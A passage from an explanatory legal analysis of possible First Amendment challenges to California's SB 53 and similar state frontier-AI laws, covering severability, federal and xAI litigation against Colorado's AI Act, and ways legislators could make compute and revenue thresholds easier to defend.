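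State law governs the choice, even in federal court. California courts ask whether the rest of the statute would still be grammatical and workable without the invalid part, and whether the legislature would have enacted it that way. In *Kopp v. Fair Political Practices Commission* (1995), the California Supreme Court said that judges may rewrite a statute to save it if the new version closely follows a policy the legislature clearly expressed. A federal judge may be reluctant to impose a new duty on Birch, which is not a party. The judge could instead stop California from enforcing the duty against Alder and leave the next step to the legislature. Alternatively, an appeals court could ask the California Supreme Court what the statute would mean without the revenue threshold.

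Alder therefore has good reason to focus its challenge on the duty. If the duty is unconstitutional because it forces companies to give opinions, extending it to Birch would make the problem worse, so the court would have to block the duty. Alder could still cite Birch's exemption as evidence that the state does not really need the information.

### Has anyone sued?

No one appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 in court by early December 2026. The industry groups that opposed SB 53 made their objections to legislators.

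A general reluctance to sue doesn't explain the absence of lawsuits, since xAI, which probably belongs to the upper tier, challenged AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota between December 2025 and July 2026. The large developers may consider SB 53 a small burden because several of them published safety frameworks before the law required it. They may also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide the training-data case.

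The federal government could also bring a challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The order emphasises claims that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with federal rules, but the research group LawAI explains that the task force may use any other legal ground. Trump also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the list was to focus on laws that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in possible violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 compels disclosures but does not control outputs.

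The order names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination by AI systems. In February, two Republican members of Congress, one from New York, asked the Commerce Department to add the RAISE Act to its list, S&P Global (2026) reports. The Justice Department created the task force in January, but the Commerce Department had not published its list by June 22, according to TechFreedom's Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

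So far, the Justice Department's main action has been in Colorado. xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the department asked to join the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, a senior official, accusing Colorado of forcing "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department stepped in, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first victory, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

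The Colorado case is a poor guide to a challenge against SB 53. The state had already agreed to a pause, so the court's order is weak evidence of who would have won. The federal complaint also relied on equal protection rather than free speech, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Jung adds that the Justice Department relied on a private company to bring the lawsuit and would face greater difficulties alone. A First Amendment claim against SB 53 would be especially difficult for the department to bring alone because the speech rights belong to the developers, so it would probably need one of them to sue first.

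In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another group, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its focus on AI misuse does not by itself suggest a campaign against state transparency laws.

In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit on November 15 that accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If California ever accuses a developer of breaking SB 53's publication duties, the developer could raise a First Amendment defense, and a court might rule on the thresholds in deciding that defense.

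### How could legislators make a threshold easier to defend?

Legislators could begin by explaining each threshold separately. For compute, they could record what researchers know about the abilities of models just above and below the line. For revenue, they could estimate what a framework costs to write and show why a company like Birch would struggle to pay for it. They should avoid saying that large developers have too much influence over public debate, because a court could treat that as a preference about speech.

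They could also allow exceptions to the thresholds. A developer above the compute threshold might be exempted if it showed that its model is no more capable than models the law doesn't cover. An agency might add a developer below either threshold if tests showed that its model was dangerous. These exceptions would address the cases of Birch and of Dogwood, the small company that copied a larger model's abilities. But an official who can choose companies one at a time could use that power to punish a critic, so the law would need written criteria based on capabilities, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. Similarly, Salib and colleagues thought SB 1047 could have become unconstitutional if officials had rejected every company's safety certification without reading it.

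Regular review would help a state show that it still has a reason for the threshold. California already requires an annual review, but the legislature may ignore the recommendations. A stronger law could make the thresholds expire after three years, for example, unless legislators renewed them with new findings. But a divided legislature might then let the whole law lapse by accident.

The state could narrow the gap between Alder's duties and Birch's by requiring Birch to publish a two-page statement on how it tests for catastrophic risk. A challenger could then no longer accuse the state of ignoring an equally dangerous model. But more companies would have to speak, so this would help the state only if the duty itself were constitutional.

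For that reason, the content of the duty deserves at least as much care as the threshold. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect disclosures to products and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For SB 53, this might mean requiring a developer to publish what it tested, how it ran the tests and how the model scored. The developer could send its forecasts to the state in confidence. This would answer Alder's argument that the public does not need to read the forecasts, but the First Amendment question would remain because even confidential reports can count as compelled speech.

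Finally, a legislature could specify what happens if a court rejects the revenue threshold. One sentence could extend the framework duty to every frontier developer from a future date, or end the duty for everyone until legislators set a new threshold. Large developers might be less eager to sue if winning would only extend the duty to their rivals.
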